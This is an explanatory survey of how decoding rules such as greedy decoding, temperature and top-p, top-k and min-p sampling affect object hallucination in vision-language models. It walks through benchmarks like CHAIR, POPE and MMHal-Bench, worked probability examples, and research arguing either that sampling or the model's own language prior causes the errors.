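# Why sampling low-probability tokens raises hallucination risk in vision-language models

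## How a vision-language model picks its words, and how invented content is counted

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Some answers mention things that the picture does not contain. Researchers call such unsupported text hallucination. It matters most to people who cannot check the picture themselves. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) note in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* that many visually impaired users would rather have an incomplete caption than a false one.

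The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, called the decoding rule, uses those probabilities to choose one. Some decoding rules always choose the most probable token. Others sample at random, so they occasionally choose an improbable token, and the rest of the answer has to continue from it. Researchers disagree about how much hallucination comes from sampling improbable tokens and how much would remain if the model always chose the most probable one. Most of the controlled experiments use open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are weaker than the strongest current systems.

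### From image to probabilities

A typical model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Google's open model Gemma 3, which divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. Averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces these to 256 "visual tokens". Other models keep more detail. *VTCBench* (2025) counts 1,024 visual tokens for the same image in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in the newer Qwen3-VL.

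The user's prompt becomes tokens too, and the language model receives the visual and text tokens as one sequence, then works much as a text-only model would. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, stress that the image enters only at the input and that a decoder trained on text generates the output. Such a decoder has a strong language prior, which is a set of expectations based on text patterns alone, whatever the image shows. For example, plenty of text continues "a plate of food with broccoli and a" with "fork".

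At each step the language model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The score depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from improbable tokens to probable ones, and a temperature above 1 does the reverse. In effect, temperature raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities before rescaling and $T = 2$ takes their square roots.

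The exponential function is never zero, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that even tokens that would make no sense as a continuation must receive some probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more, most steps have a long tail of tokens that each have low probability. Changing the temperature makes the tail heavier or lighter but does not remove it.

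### Decoding rules

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search is also deterministic, but it looks for a probable sequence by keeping the few most probable partial answers at each step and extending all of them. Direct sampling, also known as ancestral or pure sampling, draws the next token at random from the full vocabulary, in proportion to its probability at temperature 1.

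Between greedy decoding and direct sampling lies truncation, which removes improbable tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest and then draws. The truncation rules differ only in where they cut:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p sampling, from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. (The plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding, a family of methods against hallucination, uses the same cutoff.)
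- ε-sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold ε.
- η-sampling does the same but lowers the threshold when the probabilities are spread over many tokens.

A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. In a photograph, a plate and a mug sit on an otherwise bare table. The model has written "Next to the plate is a", and for simplicity only five tokens can follow: "mug" with probability 0.55, "cup" with 0.25, "fork" with 0.12, "knife" with 0.06 and "candle" with 0.02. "Mug" and "cup" both fit the picture, while the other three name things that are not there.

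| Rule | Tokens it can choose | Chance of naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | mug | 0% |
| Direct sampling | all five | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | all five | 5% |
| Temperature 2, no truncation | all five | 37% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | mug, cup | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | mug, cup, fork | 13% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | mug, cup, fork, knife | 18% |
| ε- and η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | all five | 20% |

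For top-p, the running total goes 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 and passes 0.9 at "fork". For min-p, the cutoff is a tenth of 0.55, or 0.055, and the probability of "knife" is just above it. The ε of 0.0009 is a typical value for a real vocabulary. It removes nothing here because the example leaves out the thousands of far less probable tokens that it would normally remove.

Users often combine truncation with temperature, and the order matters. Applying a temperature of 2 first lowers the probability of "mug" to 0.38, and top-p at 0.9 then keeps "knife" as well.

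The zeros in the table depend on the order of the invented probabilities. If "fork" had been the most probable token, greedy decoding would have chosen it every time, and no truncation rule of this kind would have removed it.

Each rule has a known weakness. A fixed k is too small where hundreds of words would do and too large where only one or two would. Top-p has a different problem, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, illustrate with a text that begins "Donald". The text-only model GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, so top-p at 0.95 removed every other continuation, including quite probable ones. Their ε-sampling avoids this, but it fails after a word like "The", where top-p kept more than ten thousand candidates and a fixed threshold would have to be impractically small to do the same. Hence η-sampling,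 with the threshold

$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\exp(-h)\right)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads. The flatter the distribution, the larger $h$ and the lower the threshold.

All of this comes from text-only generation. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin used top-k for writing stories in 2018. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p and gave the standard argument for truncation. Its analysis used 5,000 passages in which GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continued the openings of web documents. Beam search got stuck repeating itself, in one sample with the name of a Mexican university, and direct sampling drifted into gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable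 but have too high a combined probability. With a suitable p, top-p produced text about as predictable to the model as human writing is, while text from direct sampling was much less predictable.

Later work helped explain why cutting the tail helps. Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text that people write and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution that spreads a little probability over everything. In this view, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability under the true distribution. This rules out continuations that nobody would write, but it does not guarantee that the text matches the image, for example that a fork it mentions is on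 the table.

Holtzman and colleagues also distinguished open-ended generation, such as stories, from tasks like translation, where the input largely determines the output and loops and blandness are less of a problem. Describing a photograph seems closer to translation. Yet Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* that vision-language models use sampling rules taken from text models, often without any justification specific to the task.

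### What counts as hallucination

The simplest kind is object hallucination, which is naming a thing that is not in the image. An attribute hallucination gives a real object the wrong properties, such as its colour or shape, and a relation hallucination gets the relation between real objects wrong. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of each from LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. Asked whether the jam on a slice of toast was strawberry, LLaVA answered yes, though there was no jam. It described the yellow cap of a fire hydrant as red, and it said a yellow boat was behind a white yacht when the boat was in front.

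Some researchers define hallucination more broadly. *KnowHal* (2026), a recent benchmark, counts errors of knowledge as well as errors about entities, attributes and relations. But most measurements focus on objects, largely because they are the easiest to check, since large image collections already come with lists of what each picture contains. The most used of these collections is COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which annotators marked every instance of 80 kinds of object.

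### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues built their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), on COCO. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms onto the 80 categories ("player" counts as a person) and compares them with a reference list for the image. That list combines the marked objects with the objects mentioned in captions that people wrote. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources, because annotators had marked dining tables but not coffee tables, while human captions leave out much of what is visible. Two numbers result:

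$$\text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

Their example has two captions for one photograph. One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", and another wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The photograph has no bench. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIR-S is 50%. Together the captions mention objects five times (woman, phone and bench in the first, woman and phone in the second), and one of those mentions is the absent bench, so CHAIR-I is 20%.

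CHAIR covers only the 80 categories. A caption whose only error is an invented lamp, which is not among them, gets a perfect score, and so does one whose only error is calling a blue bus red. CHAIR also doesn't penalize omissions, which makes it sensitive to caption length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of image. Average caption length rose from 64.3 to 90.7, and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Comparisons of decoding rules by CHAIR therefore have to report caption length too, since a rule that only shortens captions can appear to reduce hallucination.

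### POPE

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". The usual version has three sets of 3,000 questions, called splits. Each split has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The questions about present objects are the same in every split, but the absent objects differ. In the random split they are drawn at random, in the popular split they are the objects most frequent in the whole collection, and in the adversarial split they are the objects that most often appear with what is in the picture, like a fork with a plate. Li and colleagues based this design on their finding that about half of the hallucinated objects in captions were among the ten most common in COCO.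 *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version with 27,000 questions, which adds two other image collections.

Researchers score models on POPE by accuracy and by F1, which combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"). Because half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy but an F1 of 67%. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in one of the early models they tested, which had perfect recall and an accuracy of 50.03% on the random split.

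POPE's main limitation for studying decoding is its one-word answers. Sampling has only one chance to produce an error, in what is nearly a choice between two tokens, whereas a hundred-token caption has a hundred such chances, and an early error can affect later words. Sun and colleagues also found that a model's yes/no answers may be inconsistent with its detailed descriptions.

The labels are another weakness. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and a further 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no" labels, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models by F1. Many current open models already get more than 90% right on both kinds of question, so wrong labels now account for much of their remaining measured error. In *SpecLook* (2026), of 234 POPE answers marked as errors under the original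 labels, 137 were right under the corrected labels and 41 were dropped as ambiguous.

### MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues designed MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination in free-form answers, covering other errors as well as invented objects. Its 96 questions, each with its own image, cover eight question types and twelve topics. The types include attributes, counting, spatial relations, comparisons and questions about something not in the image. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, where 3 or more means no hallucination. Papers usually report the average rating and the share of answers with a hallucination.

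The version of GPT-4 that Sun and colleagues used could not take images, so it compared each answer with a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. For answers from two models, its verdicts on whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human verdicts in 94% of cases. That is good agreement, but the remaining 6% is as large as many of the differences that papers report between methods. Sun and colleagues concede that an evasive answer can also do well, since an uninformative reply without false claims still earns a 3.

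The bigger problem is that the benchmark has only 96 questions. One answer moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, and for a model that hallucinates on half the questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly ten points either way. Each type has only twelve questions, too few to tell whether a decoding rule affects counting differently from colour. Sun and colleagues also chose the questions to make a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA fail, so a model's rate on MMHal-Bench does not estimate how often it hallucinates in ordinary use.

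## The view that unlikely words carry the errors

Some researchers blame sampling itself for many hallucinations. They argue that the most probable word is usually the one that fits the image, so a random draw replaces a right word with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Chen and colleagues make the fullest case in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, which studies short answers to questions about pictures and recommends greedy decoding as the default for that task.

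### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model may spread its probability over several words because they are synonyms or because the image doesn't show enough to tell which is right. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a sofa, and the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5 and "couch" 0.4. Both words are right, so a random draw between them only varies the wording. Now suppose the photograph shows a small animal half hidden behind a fence, and the model gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4. Only one of these can be right, so if the animal is a dog, drawing "cat" is an error.

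Statisticians call the sofa-or-couch kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the dog-or-cat kind epistemic. A decoding rule uses only the probabilities, which are the same in both examples, so it treats them the same way. This is a problem for top-p and η-sampling, which admit more candidates when the probabilities are spread out. In a story, spread-out probabilities often mean that many continuations are acceptable, but for the animal behind the fence they mean that the model cannot identify it, and admitting more candidates adds more wrong animals.

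Chen and colleagues contend that uncertainty in visual question answering is usually epistemic. The answers are mostly numbers, colours, and yes or no, and a chart bar that represents 2.6 has only one correct value. To check whether their scoring program had marked sampled answers wrong just for being worded differently, two team members judged a selection by hand, accepting differences of format, unit or surface form. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the program's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

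The argument applies less well to captions. A hundred-token caption has many steps where any of several words would work, mixed with steps where the model names an object that may not be in the image.

In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for text-only models that solve reasoning problems. They fed models reference answers one token at a time and recorded how highly each model ranked the actual next token. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave its top token a probability above 0.8, that token was correct 90.7% of the time and the second-ranked token 3.9% of the time. Part of that drop may not reflect real errors, because the method counts any token that differs from the reference as wrong, even "couch" for "sofa".

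Li and colleagues avoid this problem by testing complete answers. They had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answer each school maths problem 32 times and scored the most common answer. With direct sampling, that answer was right on 38.6% of problems. When they removed every token with a probability below 0.05, accuracy rose to 46.7%. Switching to greedy decoding only at steps where the top token had a probability below 0.3 raised accuracy to just 40.6%. So most of the gain came from steps where one token was fairly clearly the most likely but direct sampling sometimes picked another.

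### The cell-phone example

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, "Is there a cell phone in the image?" about a picture without one. The model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding therefore always produces the correct answer, while direct sampling wrongly produces "Yes" about once in eleven tries.

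The formulas in the previous section show how other decoding rules change that chance. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling, so the chance of "Yes" becomes 0.0077 / (0.0077 + 0.8317), or about 0.9%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which raises the chance to about 24%.

| Decoding rule | Does "Yes" remain possible? | Chance of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | no | 0% |
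| Temperature 0.5 | yes | 0.9% |
| Direct sampling (temperature 1) | yes | 8.8% |
| Temperature 2 | yes | 24% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | yes | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | no | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | yes | 8.8% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | no | 0% |

Top-k at 50 keeps "Yes" because it ranks second. Top-p at 0.9 removes it because "No" alone exceeds 0.9, but top-p at 0.95 keeps it. Min-p narrowly removes "Yes", whose 8.8% probability is below the cutoff of 9.12%, a tenth of the 91.2% for "No". If temperature is applied first, raising it to 1.1 is enough for both top-p at 0.9 and min-p to keep "Yes".

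Yin and colleagues use the example to show that the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding, which has the same form as min-p, can turn sampling into greedy decoding. They call greedy decoding the most suitable rule for yes/no questions.

"Yes" is hardly a tail token here, since it is one of only two candidate answers. The case against sampling therefore has to cover every token below the top one, including the second choice, which most truncation rules keep. Chen and colleagues take this broader position, pointing out that truncation removes part of the tail but can still leave lower-ranked candidates that fit the image less well than the top one.

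The example also favours greedy decoding because the model's most probable answer is correct. If the picture had contained a phone and the probabilities had been the same, greedy decoding would have been wrong every time, while sampling would have been right 8.8% of the time. Whether sampling does harm overall depends on how often the most probable answer is correct.

### What a random draw costs

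A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.75 on each of a set of yes/no questions, that answer should be correct for three quarters of them.

Let $c$ be the probability of the preferred answer, so $c$ is at least 0.5. Greedy decoding always returns that answer and is right with probability $c$. Direct sampling returns it with probability $c$, and it is then right with probability $c$. Otherwise sampling returns the other answer, with probability $1-c$, and that is right with probability $1-c$. The accuracy of sampling is the sum of the two cases, $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, and the gap between the rules is

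$$c - c^2 - (1-c)^2 = (2c-1)(1-c)$$

| Confidence $c$ | Greedy accuracy | Sampling accuracy | Cost of sampling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 1 |

Sampling raises the error rate most, by 12.5 points over greedy decoding, when $c$ is 0.75 and the evidence favours one answer but leaves real doubt. The increase is small when the model is nearly certain, because it rarely draws the other answer. When the evidence is ambiguous and $c$ is 0.5, errors are common, but sampling is no worse than greedy decoding because a coin toss is right as often as a fixed guess.

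With more than two possible answers, the spread of the remaining probability matters as well. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the model is calibrated, the cost is

$$c - \sum_i p_i^2 = \sum_i p_i\,(c - p_i)$$

If each answer's probability equals its chance of being correct, sampling an answer other than the most probable one lowers expected accuracy by the difference between their probabilities. When the top answer has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the other half, sampling is as accurate as greedy decoding. When a hundred rivals share that half equally, greedy decoding is still right 50% of the time, but sampling is right only about 25% of the time. This is the best arithmetical argument for avoiding improbable answers, because together they can make up half the draws even though each is almost certainly wrong.

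Real models are not perfectly calibrated. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports that vision-language models are often notably miscalibrated, though models that reason with images do better. These results are about the confidence that models express in words, which can differ from the token probabilities used in decoding. Chen and colleagues measured calibration on the probabilities themselves and based their theorem on it.

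### Chen and colleagues' theorem

The theorem gives two conditions, and if either holds, greedy decoding is at least as accurate as a given sampling rule. The theorem treats the whole answer as a single choice. For each possible answer $a$, let $q(a)$ be the probability the model assigns to it and $p(a)$ the true probability that it is correct. The calibration error is the average distance between $q$ and $p$ over the answers that a decoding rule returns. Greedy decoding and sampling return different answers, so each has its own calibration error, $E_g$ for greedy decoding and $E_s$ for sampling.

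Write $Q_g$ for the average probability that the model gives to the answers greedy decoding returns, and $Q_s$ for the same average under sampling. Accuracy is the average of $p$ over the returned answers, and on average $p$ lies no further from $q$ than the calibration error. So the accuracy of sampling, $A_s$, cannot be higher than $Q_s + E_s$. By the same reasoning, the accuracy of greedy decoding, $A_g$, cannot be lower than $Q_g - E_g$. If the highest possible value for sampling is no greater than the lowest possible value for greedy decoding, then greedy decoding must do at least as well:

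$$Q_s + E_s \le Q_g - E_g \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_s \le A_g$$

The left-hand inequality is the theorem's first condition. It requires the confidence of greedy answers minus that of sampled answers, $Q_g - Q_s$, to be at least the sum of the two calibration errors. The other condition replaces the sampled answers' calibration error with a version of the Brier score, which squares the distance between $q$ and $p$. Chen and colleagues' main check uses the first condition.

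That condition is hard to meet. For a yes/no question and direct sampling, the lead is again $(2c-1)(1-c)$, which never exceeds 12.5 points. With two calibration errors of 7 points each, the condition would fail and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Failing the condition does not make sampling better, however. Take a model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on every yes/no question but is right only 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 10 points under either rule. The condition compares 0.58 + 0.10 for sampling with 0.70 − 0.10 for greedy decoding, and it fails. Yet greedy decoding is right 60% of the time and sampling only 54%. More generally, if the preferred answer is right with probability $r$, whatever the model's confidence, the gap becomes

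$$(1-c)(2r-1)$$

Greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling on such questions whenever the model's preferred answer is right more than half the time. Good calibration is therefore enough to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion, but it isn't required.

*Decoding Game* reaches a similar recommendation without assuming good calibration. It treats text generation as a game between a Strategist, who tries to produce text that is credible under the true distribution, and Nature, who distorts that distribution to thwart the Strategist. For a single step, removing improbable tokens and rescaling the rest approximates the Strategist's best response. In more general versions of the game, greedy decoding is also close to optimal. However, this is a worst-case analysis of text, and neither rule helps when a vision-language model's language prior ranks the wrong object first.

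### The check on ChartQA

Chen and colleagues tested their first condition on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, using three open models: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion and 7 billion). They calculated the margin by which the condition holds, $Q_g - E_g - Q_s - E_s$, and found it positive for every top-k setting they plotted except k = 1, which is greedy decoding. For top-p at 0.9 with the smaller Qwen model, the margin was 0.173. Greedy decoding was also the most accurate decoding rule for all three models.

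They then used the condition to predict whether greedy decoding would beat sampling. From 200 training questions, they estimated margins for the smaller Qwen model of 0.05 at k = 2, rising to 0.28 at k = 5. These positive values predicted that greedy decoding would win on the separate validation questions, and it did have the highest accuracy there. The match is loose, because the accuracy comparison listed k values of 20 and 50. A win for greedy decoding was also easy to predict, because nearly every sampling rule loses on this benchmark.

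The margins have another problem. Chen and colleagues also list k = 1 for completeness, where $Q_g$ and $Q_s$ are equal and the margin is minus twice the calibration error. Their value of −0.5455 implies an error of about 27 points. But at temperature 1, greedy answers can lead sampled ones by at most 25 points, however many candidates there are, so no top-k rule should have a positive margin with an error that large. The numbers make more sense if each margin compares the top answer with the answer at rank k alone, which would fit Chen and colleagues' description of their calibration errors as "rank-conditioned". That comparison would be weaker evidence for greedy decoding, because a top answer can beat each lower-ranked answer on average over all questions and still do badly on the uncertain ones, where sampling most often picks a different answer.

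A simpler measurement supports their conclusion more directly. For 1,920 ChartQA questions, they took the smaller Qwen model's five most probable answers and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. The top answer had an average probability of 87.6% and was correct 86.2% of the time. The second answer averaged 7.8% and was correct 7.4% of the time, and the fifth averaged 0.8% and was correct 0.7% of the time. Errors can cancel out in these averages, but they show that on charts the model's second choice is usually wrong.

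### The exception

Chen and colleagues single out one case where sampling did better, which was LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Top-p at temperature 1 reached 35.67% accuracy, against 34.78% for greedy decoding. They explain that LLaVA-1.5 was less well calibrated on its top answers than the Qwen models, and that poor calibration there can shrink or remove the advantage of greedy decoding. On ChartQA, greedy decoding's lead over the best sampling rule was also smaller for LLaVA-1.5, at 1.5 points against about 2 for each Qwen model.

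The formula for the gap on a yes/no question, $(1-c)(2r-1)$, suggests how this could work. An overconfident model has a high $c$ and a lower $r$. The high $c$ shrinks the gap because sampling seldom departs from the favourite answer and so does little harm. But overconfidence alone cannot make the gap negative, because that requires the favourite answer to be wrong more than half the time.

Chance is also a plausible explanation. The top-p figure is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of 0.88 points, almost exactly the size of its lead. It is also the best of 18 combinations of sampling rule and temperature that Chen and colleagues ran on MMMU with this model, and with differences this small, one of the 18 could easily come out ahead by luck. The exception shows that sampling need not reduce accuracy much on questions a model mostly gets wrong, but it is weak evidence that sampling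 helps.

### Stronger models

All of these models are small. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, tested larger commercial ones on images of coloured points. Each image shows a blue set of points and a red copy that someone could line up with it by shifting, rotating or rescaling, and the questions ask, for example, which way the red points should move. Raising the temperature from 0, which is greedy decoding, to 1 changed average accuracy as follows:

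| Model | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5 |
| Grok-4.20 | +5 |
| GPT-4o | −11 |

Each average covers 11 kinds of question with 50 examples apiece, so a change of a few points could be noise. The loss for GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, is too large to be noise. The newer models had no measurable loss, which suggests that sampling may not hurt stronger models the way it was found to hurt small ones, at least on this task.

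On some questions that offered two directions, sampling appeared to help a good deal. GPT-5.4 gained 18 points on one such group and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17. Gazak and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding can settle on the wrong candidate, while sampling allows the other to be chosen. With 50 questions per group, 18 points is only nine answers, and these gains are among the largest in many comparisons. Still, this mechanism can produce a gain of that size, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a model always prefers "up", giving it a probability of 0.95 when "up" is correct and 0.6 when "down" is correct. On a balanced set, greedy decoding answers "up" every time and scores 50%. Sampling scores 95% on one half of the questions and 40% on the other, or 67.5% overall. The model's probabilities distinguish the two kinds of image, but greedy decoding ignores the difference. Sampling is still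 a poor remedy, because a rule that answered "up" only when its probability exceeded 0.8 would get every question right.

### One draw, one whole answer

The theorem also compares greedy decoding with a single draw. A system can instead draw several answers and return the most common one. For a calibrated yes/no answer with a confidence of 0.75, one draw is right 62.5% of the time and a majority of three draws about 67%. With more draws the figure approaches 75%, which greedy decoding reaches in one attempt. Voting therefore gains nothing over greedy decoding when the answer is a single token, but it can help when the model reasons at length before answering, because different draws can follow different lines of reasoning. For reasoning models, Chen and colleagues propose sampling the reasoning and choosing only the final answer greedily.

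A more technical problem is that the theorem assumes greedy decoding returns the most probable whole answer, when in practice it picks the most probable token at each step. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (2025) cautions, for language models in general, that making the best choice at each step need not produce the best response overall.

A made-up question about the colour of a car shows the difference. Say that the model's first token is "light" with probability 0.40, "navy" with 0.35 or "black" with 0.25. "Navy" and "black" are complete answers, while "light" continues with "blue" (0.55) or "grey" (0.45). The whole answers then have these probabilities:

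| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| navy | 0.35 |
| black | 0.25 |
| light blue | 0.22 |
| light grey | 0.18 |

Greedy decoding starts with "light" and ends with "light blue", the third most probable answer. If the model is perfectly calibrated and only one answer counts as correct, greedy decoding is right 22% of the time and direct sampling about 27%, so sampling does better here even without miscalibration. Beam search would find "navy", which would be right 35% of the time.

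This cannot happen with yes/no questions or option letters, where the answer is a single token, and it probably matters little for short chart answers when one answer is much more probable than the others. Captions can be worded in so many ways that the most probable whole caption may be very different from the one greedy decoding writes, and many different captions may be correct. Greedy decoding also scored best in the one captioning test that Chen and colleagues ran, but they present that as a separate experiment and do not claim their theorem explains it.

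## The view that the likeliest word is often already wrong

Other researchers think the error arises before decoding, in the probabilities the model assigns to each word. When a wrong word is the most likely one, greedy decoding picks it every time.

### Errors that a language model would make

Rohrbach and colleagues made this argument in 2018 about captioning networks much smaller than today's vision-language models. They generated captions with beam search, which involves no random sampling, yet 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on their main test set, depending on the model, named an object that wasn't in the image.

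To find the source of the errors, they trained two more models. One received only the image and predicted which objects were in it. The other received only the words written so far and predicted the next one. One caption, "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", mentioned a fork that wasn't in the image. The image-only model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language-only model's were fork, spoon and bowl, so the error looks like a guess based on the preceding words.

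They also rebuilt one captioner in stages, each with less access to the picture. CHAIR-S rose from 14.2% to 25.7% when they removed the features that record where things are. The versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language-only model's predictions, while the better versions made errors closer to the image-only model's. Some words seemed to trigger particular hallucinated objects. For example, "sitting" and "top" often came before a dining table that wasn't in the picture.

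### Two diagnoses

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this explanation to modern models in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They argue that the language prior dominates when the visual evidence is weak. Their example is a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As they added random noise to the image, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the colours bananas usually have in text. Noise also made models more likely to name objects that are common in the COCO dataset or that often appear alongside the objects pictured.

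Suppose that text alone makes "yellow" 20 times as likely as "black" to describe a banana, and that a clear photograph favours "black" by 100 to 1. Combined, the odds are 5 to 1 for "black". If noise weakens the photograph's evidence to 4 to 1, the combined odds become 5 to 1 for "yellow". Choosing "yellow" is reasonable when the picture is blurred, since most bananas are not black. It is a fault only if the photograph is clear and the model gives it too little weight. Leng and colleagues' noise experiments demonstrate the reasonable choice, but separate evidence is needed to show that models give clear photographs too little weight.

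Yin and colleagues instead argue that models often fail to connect a concept to the right part of the image, so the prior has little visual evidence to outweigh. They asked LLaVA-1.5 how many uncut fruits were in a picture. It answered four, then three, two and none as the noise increased. They infer that noise hides parts of the picture and the model counts whatever it can still detect. They blame the hallucination on the concept "uncut".

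The example cannot show that the model misunderstood "uncut", because Yin and colleagues first call the answer "four" a hallucination, then call the same answer correct when contrastive decoding produces it. Their results on POPE are better evidence of the effect of noise. On adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection, noise reduced the share of "yes" answers from 54.0% to 41.3%. The absent objects in those questions usually appear alongside the objects in the picture, so a prior based on such pairings should have raised the share.

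The diagnoses differ on whether a model that makes an error still has the information it needs to answer correctly. If its language prior outweighed good visual evidence, rewording the question or suppressing the prior should recover the right answer from the same model and image. These methods have nothing to recover if the model never connected the concept to the image.

### Taking the image away, and asking again

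Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, ran two tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. (They are a different group from the makers of MMHal-Bench.)

Researchers had a vision-language model caption a photograph of young men playing a video game, using greedy decoding. They then fed it the same caption without the photograph and compared its token probabilities at each step with those from the first run. Many tokens had almost the same probabilities either way. The photograph changed the probabilities most at the beginning of the caption and at the first words of some later sentences.

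This is suggestive, but it is only one caption, and its earlier words stayed in place. After "playing a video game on a Nintendo", "Wii" is easy to guess without the picture. The earlier words came from the image and still describe what it showed, so a token can be both easy to predict from text and correct.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to detect inaccurate passages in captions from the model's internal activations, using labels from object detectors. Its F1 score on inaccurate passages was 0.64 with activations from the run without the image, 0.66 with activations from the run with the image, and 0.72 with the difference between the two sets. So a weak response to the image does help to identify hallucination. But the score of 0.64 without the image is surprisingly high, and they suspect that the classifier had partly learned where in a caption errors tend to occur.

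The second test used 500 captions written by LLaVA. A text-only model listed the objects mentioned in each caption, and Sun and colleagues then gave LLaVA the image and asked about each object, with questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?" LLaVA answered "No" about 10% of the time, contradicting its own caption. In those cases, the object detectors usually didn't find the object either.

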